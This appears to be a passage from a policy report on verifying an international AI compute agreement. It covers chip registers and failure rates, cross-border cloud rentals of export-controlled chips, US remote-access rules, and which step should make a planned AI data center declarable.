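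128 × 125 ÷ 989 ≈ 16 H100s

The V100's maximum speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and the H100's is 989 trillion. The V100s also have more total memory than 16 H100s, so the cluster would exceed the registration threshold in the 2025 draft agreement if the V100 counted as an AI chip. The whole system would have cost about $22,000 to build in March 2026, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025. It would be less useful for training than the H100s because its memory and links are slower.

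A transfer trigger of 1,000 H100-equivalents would miss a lot of this trade. On the same 16-bit comparison, an exporter could send nearly 8,000 V100s abroad without advance notice, and they would cost less than $500,000. Owners would also be tempted to sell or lose a $60 chip rather than destroy it if certifying its destruction cost $100. The verification body could keep the cost down by witnessing the destruction of a pallet of chips and attaching the list of serial numbers to one certificate.

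### How errors build up between updates

At 9 per cent a year, failures at a site with 100,000 chips would cause:

100,000 × 0.09 ÷ 365 ≈ 25 replacements a day

24.7 × 90 ≈ 2,200 replacements between 90-day updates

The number of errors grows in proportion to the time between updates, so a list updated every 30 days would accumulate about 740 errors before each update. On a randomly chosen day, a list would on average be half an interval old and contain half as many errors as it would just before an update.

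A state also has to update its register as it adds chips and as chips move between sites. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The table applies that rate to a state with one million H100-equivalents. It assumes that each chip is one H100-equivalent, that 9 per cent fail each year and that owners move another 5 per cent between sites. The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative.

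| Time since last update | Failed and replaced | Moved between sites | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,700 | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 30 days | 7,400 | 4,100 | 103,000 |
| 90 days | 22,000 | 12,000 | 342,000 |
| 365 days | 90,000 | 50,000 | 2,300,000 |

Growth causes by far the most errors, and because it compounds, lengthening the interval between updates makes it disproportionately worse. The number of physical chips would grow more slowly than in the table, because newer chips are more powerful. New chips also arrive in deliveries large enough to require separate notices. If those notices work, about 34,000 wrong entries remain after 90 days, or 3.4 per cent of the original million. Moving chips between sites leaves the national total correct, but an inspector at either site would find a discrepancy that failures could not explain.

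### When a mismatch is ordinary turnover

An inspector needs to know how many mismatches to expect. If the failure rate at Eastbank really were 9 per cent a year, chance would rarely move the number of replacements in 90 days more than about 100 from 2,200. The main uncertainty is the rate. At 1 per cent a year there would be about 250 replacements, and at 17 per cent about 4,200.

A flat allowance of 2,200 would therefore be dangerous. If Eastbank's true failure rate were 1 per cent, its owner could remove almost 2,000 working chips, replace them and stay within the allowance. In a secret data center, the removed chips would draw about 2.6 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW. The allowance should instead be based on each site's repair history, which the verification body could compare with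 the manufacturer's record of returned chips.

Newer lists also make it easier to detect swapped chips by sampling. Suppose an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen chips at Eastbank, where 9 per cent fail each year. The third column gives the number of mismatches that ordinary failures alone would reach less than 1 per cent of the time. The last column gives the number of chips, besides those that failed, that someone would have to swap for the sample to have an even chance of reaching that number.

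| Age of the list | Expected mismatches | Suspicious number | Other swaps needed for an even chance of suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 | 4 | 1,100 |
| 30 days | 2.2 | 7 | 1,500 |
| 90 days | 6.7 | 14 | 2,300 |
| 365 days | 27 | 40 | 4,200 |

A list of spares would help even more than a larger sample. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. They project that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. For Eastbank, that means 5,000 to 20,000 additional chips with a legitimate reason to be there. If the register left them out, an owner could claim that almost any undeclared chips were spares.

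If the register includes spares, inspectors can trace most mismatches. Suppose Eastbank starts the quarter with 100,000 installed chips and 5,000 listed spares. After 90 days it has used 2,200 spares, returned 1,500 failed chips to the manufacturer and destroyed 200. If no new chips have arrived, the number on site should be:

105,000 − 1,500 − 200 = 103,300

The site should hold 103,300 chips: 100,000 installed, 2,800 spares and 500 failed chips in the storeroom. The inspector can check any unfamiliar serial number in the hall against the list of spares. The manufacturer's receipts should account for the 1,500 returned chips, and destruction certificates for the 200 destroyed chips. If the inspector finds only 102,300 chips on site, a high failure rate does not explain the missing 1,000.

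The tolerance for the total can therefore be close to zero, with a small allowance for clerical errors and parcels in transit. The tolerance for individual serial numbers can be wider at first, but the operator should be able to explain each mismatch within a few days. Inspectors also need to see the chips, because a chip that does not respond to an electronic check may still be in its slot. Cui and colleagues found that GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, so about 500 of Eastbank's 100,000 installed chips might be offline on an ordinary day.

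### The size of the world's chip stock

All these checks assume an accurate first register, which public estimates suggest would be hard to compile. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, but it had traced only about 3 million, or 15 per cent, to specific data centers. Its search covered only large sites, so governments with access to company records could do much better.

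The first register should be easier to compile because ownership is concentrated. Five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure is for the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled chips. Full lists from those five companies would cover most of the world's capacity, though some of their data centers are outside the United States.

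The estimates have the same timing problem as a state's declaration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figures mainly follow sales, which a manufacturer may record when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Sales totals also include chips that have since failed or been scrapped, so they don't show how many still exist.

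Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work will trace many of them and leave about a million unaccounted for.

Owners could hide as many chips again among routine failures if they did not have to prove what happened to failed chips. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, about 5,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would fail every day, and the total would reach a million in less than seven months. At 1 per cent, it would take about five years.

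## Renting AI chips remotely across borders

A chip register can list every serial number correctly and still not show who is using the chips. Customers rent AI chips over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Jakarta without moving them. Until November 2026, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but largely left those companies free to rent the same chips abroad. An AI agreement could require states to declare large rentals. Treating every rental as a transfer would produce millions of notices and add little at sites that inspectors already monitor.

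### How a rental works

A customer signs a contract with a cloud provider for a number of chips, for anything from an hour to several years. The provider assigns servers and gives the customer remote control of them. The customer uploads its code and data, runs the training job and downloads the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the download takes:

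2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

The result of months of computing can therefore leave the country in less than half an hour.

Renting chips to someone in another country does not change the register in the 2025 draft agreement, which lists the chips, their locations and the links between them. Outside observers also miss remote users, because satellite images cannot show who has logged in. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data center in Indonesia holds the equivalent of 84,000 H100s, and it names Oracle as the owner.

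A rental also divides control of the chips. The tenant decides what to run on them, while the owner can cut off access or refuse to renew the contract. If an agreement defines a transfer as a change of location, owner or controller, a long rental of a whole cluster might count as a transfer.

### Chinese companies' rentals in Japan and Southeast Asia

The best-documented case involves Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell data analysis and marketing services. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was renting Nvidia's B200 chips from Datasection. The B200 is a more powerful successor to the H100, and the United States does not allow its sale to China. Datasection owned the chips and kept them in a data center near Osaka, according to Benzinga (2025). It had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer for much of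 its planned stock of 15,000 chips, according to the Financial Times report as quoted by Wccftech.

Datasection first earned money from AI chips in September 2025, and by 18 May 2026 it was operating 20,180 of them in Japan, Australia and Thailand, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Almost all its revenue from the chips came through one intermediary, the Tokyo company NauNau Japan. Datasection says the final customer is one of the world's largest cloud providers, but that it cannot name the customer because of confidentiality. It has neither confirmed nor denied that the customer is Tencent.

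A register of locations and owners would have correctly listed Datasection's chips in three countries without showing that Tencent used them. A column for the tenant might not have helped, because Datasection could have entered NauNau Japan there. The rule would have to require declarations to name the final user and its parent company, and override any confidentiality clause in the contract.

The second case is smaller, but the chain of sales is clearer. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks with about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. PC Gamer wrote that the chips had "made their way to China", but Tom's Hardware's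 *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs by exploiting* describes an Indonesian company operating them in Jakarta. INF Tech could use the chips much as if it had imported them, which may explain the conflicting accounts.

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud on a much larger rental in Malaysia, of 36,000 B200s worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said at the time that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million. A provider of that size would be unlikely to buy 25 times as much hardware without a customer in mind. If the transfer notice had to name any customer already under contract, the verification body could therefore learn about the tenant when the chips arrived.

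These cases do not show that anyone broke the law. Nvidia said that export rules "by design" allowed approved firms to build such clouds outside controlled countries, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

### Why export controls did not cover rentals

American export controls were designed for things that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. In its view, foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download the software or receive controlled technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that export controls therefore did not stop data centers from serving customers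 in countries to which exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence.

The US government tried twice before 2026 to deal with this. In one attempt, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023 President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office a year later. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) still described cloud services in February 2026 as having no dedicated system of controls.

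Even if the department had finalised the rule, it would probably not have covered Datasection. The proposal applied to American providers and foreign resellers of their services, whereas Datasection is a Japanese company with its own chips.

The other attempt was part of the worldwide licensing system that the government issued in January 2025 but never enforced. For some sales, buyers had to promise not to transfer chips outside a list of 18 countries, and renting out access counted as a transfer, according to JD Supra. For shipments above a total processing performance of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first export. Japan was on the list but China was not, so a Japanese buyer that had made this promise could not have rented its chips to a customer in China.

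### The new American rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The November 2026 rule that withdrew most of this licensing system also introduced a narrower control on rentals. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as bringing remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will be used in a data center that provides significant computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. For H100s:

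12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Two features of the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, would be useful in an AI agreement. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. If a data center in Thailand switches 1,000 H100s from a Thai customer to a Chinese one, that can count as a transfer even though the chips stay in place.

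Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and companies that relied on the 2009 opinion may dispute them.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the listed countries must also identify their end users. Customer identification has therefore returned as a condition on chips, and this time it applies to foreign providers. The rule, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), requires them to look beyond the customer named on the contract to "any direct or indirect ownership or control". Datasection, for example, would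 have to check who owns or controls NauNau Japan.

But the rule still depends on the export or transfer of a chip, so it seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law, to extend its authority to cloud services. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025, and the House had passed it by February 2026. In mid-November it was still not law.

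The Act mainly clarifies what BIS has the power to regulate, so it would not by itself produce a list of tenants. BIS would still have to write rules, and Tang and Tran expect those rules to require stricter checks on customers. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports are a poor basis for a declaration, because a provider that reports nothing may have had nothing to report or may have chosen not to report it.

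The American rule is also one-sided. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the United States announced it, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that required naming only Chinese tenants, so any duty to declare tenants would have to apply to American companies too.

### Four ways to declare who uses the chips

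An agreement could record access by owner, by host state, by large tenant or by training run.

| Declaration | Who has the information | How often it changes | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | The owner | Every few years | Little beyond the size of each company's stock |
| By host state, as totals for each foreign country | Cloud providers, which report to their government | Daily in detail, more slowly in total | Little, unless one customer dominates |
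| By large tenant | The provider, or sometimes only an intermediary | Every few weeks to every few years | Customers' names and the size of their contracts |
| By training run | The tenant | Every few days to every few months | When a company is training a model, and roughly how large it is |

Declaring owners is the easiest option, but all of Datasection's chips would appear as Japanese. Totals reported by the host state would reveal more. For example, Japan might report that companies with Chinese parents were renting 12,000 chips there, without naming the companies. But if one contract made up nearly all of that total, as it apparently would have in Datasection's case, rivals could easily guess the customer.

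A training-run declaration, which the 2025 draft requires for large runs, is closest to what an agreement would regulate. But the provider may not know whether a tenant is using a rented cluster to train a model or to answer users' questions, so the verification body would have to rely on what the tenant reports. The declaration would also give the body the information that AI companies guard most carefully.

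Declaring large tenants is the best compromise because providers already meter usage for billing. The threshold is hard to set because, as Tang and Tran describe, a customer could spread its work over many small rentals that each stay below it. Members of their working group thought that if a job could be split across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of job that worried policymakers. Linking the accounts could mean comparing payment details and patterns of use, which would affect researchers and small companies with nothing to hide.

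A minimum duration creates another loophole. If only rentals of 30 days or more counted, a customer could take 20,000 chips for 29 days and avoid the rule, while a customer with 1,000 chips for 30 days would have to be declared. It would be better to count chip-hours. Suppose the trigger were one million H100-hours in any 90 days, added up across all companies with the same parent. On the draft's assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed, this allows:

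10⁶ × 3,600 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

To avoid being declared, a customer planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations would then have to split it among at least 28 apparently unrelated companies. That is still possible, but much harder than opening ten accounts. If an agreement used the draft's limit of 10²⁴, the trigger would have to be lower, and many more ordinary customers would exceed it.

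### A tenant for six weeks

Suppose the hypothetical Eastbank site is full in year 3 and a local company rents 20,000 of its 100,000 chips. The company doesn't need them for a while, so from 15 April to 26 May Eastbank's owner rents them to a company in another country. The local company returns on 27 May. The new tenant has used:

20,000 × 24 × 42 ≈ 20 million chip-hours

The ordinary chip register is correct throughout, because the same 20,000 chips stay in the same hall under the same owner. If the agreement also requires Eastbank's state to declare large tenants, the result depends on both the rule's wording and the reporting interval. In this table, quarterly reports represent the 90-day rule.

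| Rule | What it records about the foreign tenant | When the verification body learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly list of tenants on 31 December | Nothing | Never |
| Yearly list of all tenants during the year | The full six weeks | 31 December, seven months after the rental ends |
| Quarterly list of tenants on the last day | Nothing | Never |
| Quarterly list of all tenants during the quarter | The full six weeks | 30 June, five weeks after the rental ends |
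| Notice within 14 days of each change | The start and the end | By 29 April and 9 or 10 June |

A list of tenants on one day misses this rental because it begins and ends between two reporting dates. If the dates of a six-week rental were random, a quarterly list would include it about 46 per cent of the time (42 ÷ 91) and a yearly list about 12 per cent of the time. But the owner and the tenant know the reporting dates, so they could schedule the rental to avoid them. Asking for all tenants since the last report solves this with almost no extra work, since the provider has the invoices.

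An event-driven notice would arrive with four weeks of the rental left, giving inspectors time to ask questions. Whether it could prevent a violation depends on the limit. At half speed, 20,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so the run could be over long before the notice was due. Over the full six weeks they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶, a notice after 14 days would be early enough unless the tenant was combining the chips with others elsewhere.

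Under the stricter limit, the state would have to give notice before the rental began. This is feasible because the two companies would normally negotiate a contract of this size in advance.

### The case against treating access as a transfer

The most practical objection is the volume of cloud rentals. Suppose a provider rents out 100,000 chips at a single site, in servers of eight, and each rental lasts a day on average. That makes 12,500 rentals a day, or about 4.6 million a year. This is about nine times the number of nuclear transfer reports the IAEA handles. A 14-day notice period would also end the main advantage of the cloud, that customers can get chips within minutes.

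A threshold in chip-hours would exempt nearly all of these rentals, so the objection holds against a general rule but not a narrow one. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group similarly argued that a credible threshold would apply mainly to expensive, high-end clusters and would not affect routine customers.

The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tenant's nationality may not matter if inspectors already monitor Eastbank and can check that nobody there is carrying out a forbidden training run. The limit would apply to the site, whoever was using it. Chips in a monitored hall abroad are arguably safer than chips that the tenant has bought and taken home, because the host can measure their use and switch them off. Strict rules on rentals could even be counterproductive. Tang and Tran warn that companies might buy hardware instead, including smuggled hardware, or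 move to providers in countries with looser rules.

This argument works well for an agreement that limits what anyone may do with AI chips, but it fails for one that limits how much computing each country may have, since a country at its limit could rent as much as it liked from its neighbours. Even under that kind of agreement, recording a rental as a transfer would be a mistake. If Eastbank's 20,000 chips moved to the tenant's national register for six weeks, inspectors in that country would look for chips that were not there. If both countries listed them, the world total would be 20,000 too high. The chips should stay on the host's register, with the tenant's use recorded separately and counted against the limit of the tenant's country.

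Inspectors would also have no right to enter the data centers in the Datasection and INF Tech cases, because Japan, Australia, Thailand and Indonesia would not be bound by an agreement between the United States and China. The parties could partly make up for this by declaring the large clusters that their own companies rent in countries outside the agreement. China would then have to report Tencent's rentals abroad, and the United States would have to report those of American companies. The United States would have some means of checking China's list, because the new American rule requires overseas data centers to identify their Chinese customers. China would need a similar source of information about American tenants to check the American list.

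## When a planned AI data center would have to be declared

A rule on early notice of new AI data centers must specify how large a project must be and which step triggers the notice. Power is the most practical measure of size, because developers plan a site's electricity long before they choose its chips. The notice should be due at the first binding commitment, such as a contract for land or electricity. A deadline of 180 days before opening, which a 2026 US Senate bill proposes, could easily fall after the roof is on, when satellite images can no longer show the layout inside.

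### Power, chips or money

In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated ranges for the number of data centers of all kinds in mid-2023. They gave each range a 70 per cent chance of including the true number. The table adds the number of H100s that each amount of power could support, at 1.3 kW each, and the number of entries a verification body would receive if every site reported every 90 days.

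| Threshold | H100s it could support | Data centers above it in 2023 | Register entries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 77 | 10,000 to 30,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 335 to 1,325 | 1,300 to 5,300 |
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 110 to 225 | 440 to 900 |

As Koopmanschap and Barten note, the count of data centers above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites and sites that companies run for themselves. It is also three years old. By late 2025, the largest cloud companies alone were running 1,297 large data centers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), though "large" may not mean above 10 MW there.

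The workload for early notice depends on the number of new projects, not existing sites. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, found 127 new proposals above 100 MW in 2025 (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026) and another 84, or 14 a month, in the first half of 2026 (*Giant data centers 1H26*, 2026). Even with ten messages per project between its first contract and its opening, the 2026 rate would produce about 1,700 messages a year. A lower threshold would also be manageable. Fierce Network's *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029* (2026) puts the known worldwide pipeline at almost 1,500 large data centers, many of which will take years to build.

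At the planning stage, a developer knows how much power a data center has to supply but often doesn't know which chips will go in. This is because 80 per cent of the power in the 2025 proposals is for colocation sites, where one company owns the building and its customers install their own hardware. A chip count would be closer to what an AI agreement regulates, but at this stage it is often a guess.

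Money is a worse measure. Pilz and Heim put the cost of a 20 MW data center at $100 million to $200 million excluding hardware, so a 10 MW site would cost $50 million to $100 million. At 2025 prices, 7,700 H100s would add about $240 million. A $200 million threshold would therefore cover the site if one company paid for everything, but not if a customer bought the chips.

The main drawback of using power as the test is that it also covers sites with no AI chips. AI accounts for almost 60 per cent of the power in the 2025 proposals, and the rest is for ordinary cloud and storage. Owners of such sites could file a short notice stating that they plan no AI chips. The notice would be useful because owners can change their minds after the site is built.

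### Why a fixed number of megawatts goes out of date

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold:

7,700 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents

By then, a site with as much computing capacity as 7,700 H100s would draw less than 1 MW, and nobody would have to declare it. To prevent this, an agreement could set the threshold at about 8,000 H100-equivalents and have the verification body publish the matching power figure each year. That figure would be about 10 MW at first, 6 MW a year later and 4 MW the year after that.

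Satellites would become less useful for finding unreported sites if the power threshold for declaration were lowered. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test of a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, but smaller data centers lack the large cooling towers that make big ones easy to spot. Below 10 MW, a verification body would depend more on electricity records.

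Construction notices also make little sense for clusters below a certain size. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, so there may be no building work to report. Chip transfer notices are the only practical way to track sites that small.

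How a law measures power matters as much as the threshold it sets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, enough for fewer than 400 H100s. An empty hall would not count, however much power it could supply. The regulation also defines a "rated" load, the most that the building's power and cooling can handle. An early-notice rule should use that definition, because the rated load appears in the plans.

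The EU reports cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 May. If the hypothetical Eastbank site were in the EU, its first report would be due more than 14 months after its first chips arrived. The regulation also requires operators to average the installed power over the period if it changed, so Eastbank's first report would give the power of about 80,000 chips, although the hall had held 100,000 since July. An average is reasonable for measuring energy efficiency, which is the regulation's purpose, but a chip register needs the latest figure.

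### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July. It would apply to data centers with a power demand of 25 MW or more. At least 180 days before a new site opened, its operator would have to submit first-year estimates of electricity and water use, backup power and some land-use details. Reports on actual use would follow every year, and the government would publish them. Neither the estimates nor the annual reports would have to cover chips.

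The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Finance, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5054 (119th)*. The law firm King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026).

Two other Senate bills have longer time horizons. Senator Dick Durbin's bill would require five-year projections from sites with a peak demand of 25 MW or more, according to congress.wiki's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) has a threshold of 20 MW and would also cover any company that plans to own or run such a site within five years. Having a plan is too vague a trigger for a treaty deadline, because no outsider can tell when a company formed its plan.

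### Which step makes the notice due

A more precise trigger comes from a House bill that Representative LaMonica McIver drafted in March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). A developer would have to disclose a planned AI data center at least 180 days before taking a "definitive step" to establish it. The bill defines this as an overt, verifiable action that demonstrates a significant financial or legal commitment, and lists five examples:

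- a binding contract for land, including a long lease or an option to buy
- a binding agreement with an electricity company for high-voltage power
- substantial work on the site, such as grading or excavation
- a final site plan application, or receipt of critical environmental permits
- orders that the developer cannot cancel for equipment such as generators and chillers

The bill is a domestic proposal to benefit local communities. It would require developers to inform elected officials and residents through a press release, direct mail and signs at the site, and to pay for an independent study of the environmental impact. The bill has no size threshold, so it could cover even a small AI facility.

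The list would still be useful in an international agreement. If the agreement required notice as soon as the decision to build was made, as the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 does, the first of these steps could count as the decision unless there was evidence of an earlier decision.

The table lists these steps in their usual order, although they often overlap. It also includes chip delivery and switching on the site.

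| Step | Who else would have evidence | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Land contract | The seller and often a land registry | The buyer may never build |
| Power agreement | The electricity company | Misses sites that generate their own power |
| Permits | Planning and environmental authorities | Rules differ between countries |
| Equipment orders | Makers of generators and chillers | A company may order in bulk before it chooses a site |
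| Groundbreaking | Anyone with satellite images | Leaves less time than a contract would |
| Chip delivery | The seller and shipper | Leaves no time to prepare |
| Power-on | The electricity company | The chips are already running |

The notice should be due at whichever listed step comes first, because no single step is reliable enough to use alone. A power agreement is a useful step to include, since every large data center needs electricity and a second company has a copy of the contract. But a rule based only on grid agreements could miss the largest projects in the world. As planned, the seven largest AI campuses in the Uptime Institute's list would generate 45 GW on site, without the grid.

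The 180-day notice period in McIver's bill would be hard to apply to land. A developer would have to publish the location six months before it had any right to the property, so the owner could raise the price or a rival could buy the land. An international agreement doesn't need notice that early, because notice within 14 days of the first contract would normally give inspectors a year or more before the site opened.

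### The Ajman site from above

In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW AI site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares Khazna's announcements with satellite images.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Nothing yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
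| 14–15 October 2024 | Work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | An outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| 3 April 2025 | | Unfinished foundations |
| 21 April 2025 | The steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | |
| 22 August 2025 | | A steel frame that is nearly complete at best |
| 13 November 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

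The announcement about groundbreaking was accurate, but the one about steel appears to have come about four months early. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The opening date moved by about 15 months. The original schedule was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

The next table shows how much warning different rules would have given at Ajman. The third column uses an opening date of 30 September 2025, the latest that fits the original schedule, and the last column uses 31 December 2026. For chip delivery, the table assumes that the first chips arrive a month before opening and that notice is due 14 days before that, as in the 2025 draft agreement.

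| Trigger | Date at Ajman | Warning on the first schedule | Warning on the revised schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days before groundbreaking, as in McIver's bill | 18 April 2024 | 17 months | 32 months |
| First visible activity | By 3 May 2024 | 17 months | 32 months |
| Announced groundbreaking | 15 October 2024 | 11 months | 26 months |
| 180 days before opening, as in Warner's bill | 3 April 2025 or 4 July 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
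| 14 days before the first chips | August 2025 or November 2026 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Power-on | Opening day | None | None |
| Yearly report, as in the EU | 15 May 2026 or 15 May 2027 | None, as the report is 7 months late | None, as the report is 4 months late |

Satellite images cannot date the land contract, power agreement, permits or equipment orders. The land contract almost certainly came before construction began, so it would have given more warning than groundbreaking. A verification body would need documents to establish the other dates. McIver's deadline could have been earlier than April 2024, because it depends on the first definitive step and not on groundbreaking alone.

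Six months' notice would come too late in construction to photograph the foundations, even if it left enough time to prepare an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations could reveal how many rows of server racks a hall will have. On the revised schedule, notice under Warner's rule would have been due almost eight months after the image that shows the roof well advanced. Images of the foundations might exist, but only if someone had happened to photograph the site earlier.

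Satellites are much better at following a known construction site than at finding an unknown one. Even free images, in which each pixel covers ten metres, showed the outline of the Ajman site. An exact location in the first notice would therefore let other governments follow the work remotely and check the state's progress reports.

Ajman is only one site, and Khazna announced it publicly. A government that wanted to hide a data center would not publish a schedule to compare with the images. The case is therefore stronger evidence that opening dates are unreliable than that satellites would detect cheating.

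### Plans that come to nothing

Early notices would include many data centers that are never built. The Uptime Institute expects only half of the proposals above 100 MW to go ahead, and only half of those to reach their planned power. The 2025 proposals total 181 GW, so about 45 GW would be in use. If a government treated every notice as a finished site, it would overestimate its rival's future capacity by a factor of four and might speed up its own building in response.

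However, cancellation is rare so far. Of the proposals from 2021 to 2024, developers had cancelled 3 per cent, while another 48 per cent were uncertain, delayed or stalled. A verification body would therefore need to know the status of projects that had not been cancelled as well as which ones had. The state could confirm each plan's status every 90 days with the register, and send a withdrawal notice within two weeks if the developer abandoned the project.

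These proposals are also public announcements, which a company can make before it has signed anything. A rule that requires declaration only after a binding contract is signed would exclude many of the weakest plans. It would still cover options to buy land, though a developer might take options on five sites and build on one. An agreement could exclude options and wait for the purchase, but this would give less warning.

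A state could use a withdrawal notice to hide a site. It might report a project, withdraw it once satellites were no longer monitoring the site, and then finish the building. To discourage this, withdrawn sites should stay open to inspection for several years, as eliminated facilities did under New START.

An AI agreement should treat changes of schedule more leniently. King & Spalding point out that Warner's bill would penalise negligence even though the first disclosure consists of forecasts. Under an AI agreement, a wrong forecast should not be a breach if the state corrects it promptly. Ajman's opening date would then not have put the UAE in breach in April 2025, as long as the UAE had passed on the new date.

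### Building in small phases

An owner could also stay below a threshold by dividing a project. Ajman is to have 20 halls of 5 MW each. If each hall counted as a separate data center, none would reach a 10 MW threshold, although the whole site would total 100 MW. The EU regulation comes close to allowing this, because it treats a campus as a group of data centers and requires a separate report for each.

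An agreement could solve this by adding phases together. It could count all buildings that share a site, a power supply or a parent company within a few kilometres, over perhaps five years. If an owner built 9 MW and two years later signed a contract for another 9 MW next door, the second contract would bring the total to 18 MW and make a notice due. It would also be sensible to declare the full planned size at the start, including land reserved for expansion.

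This works only if the verification body knows who the owners are. The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes that every American data center project, whatever its size, name all the companies involved before it starts operating. The list would include shell companies, end users and lenders. A treaty could require the same information with the first notice, at least for sites near the threshold.

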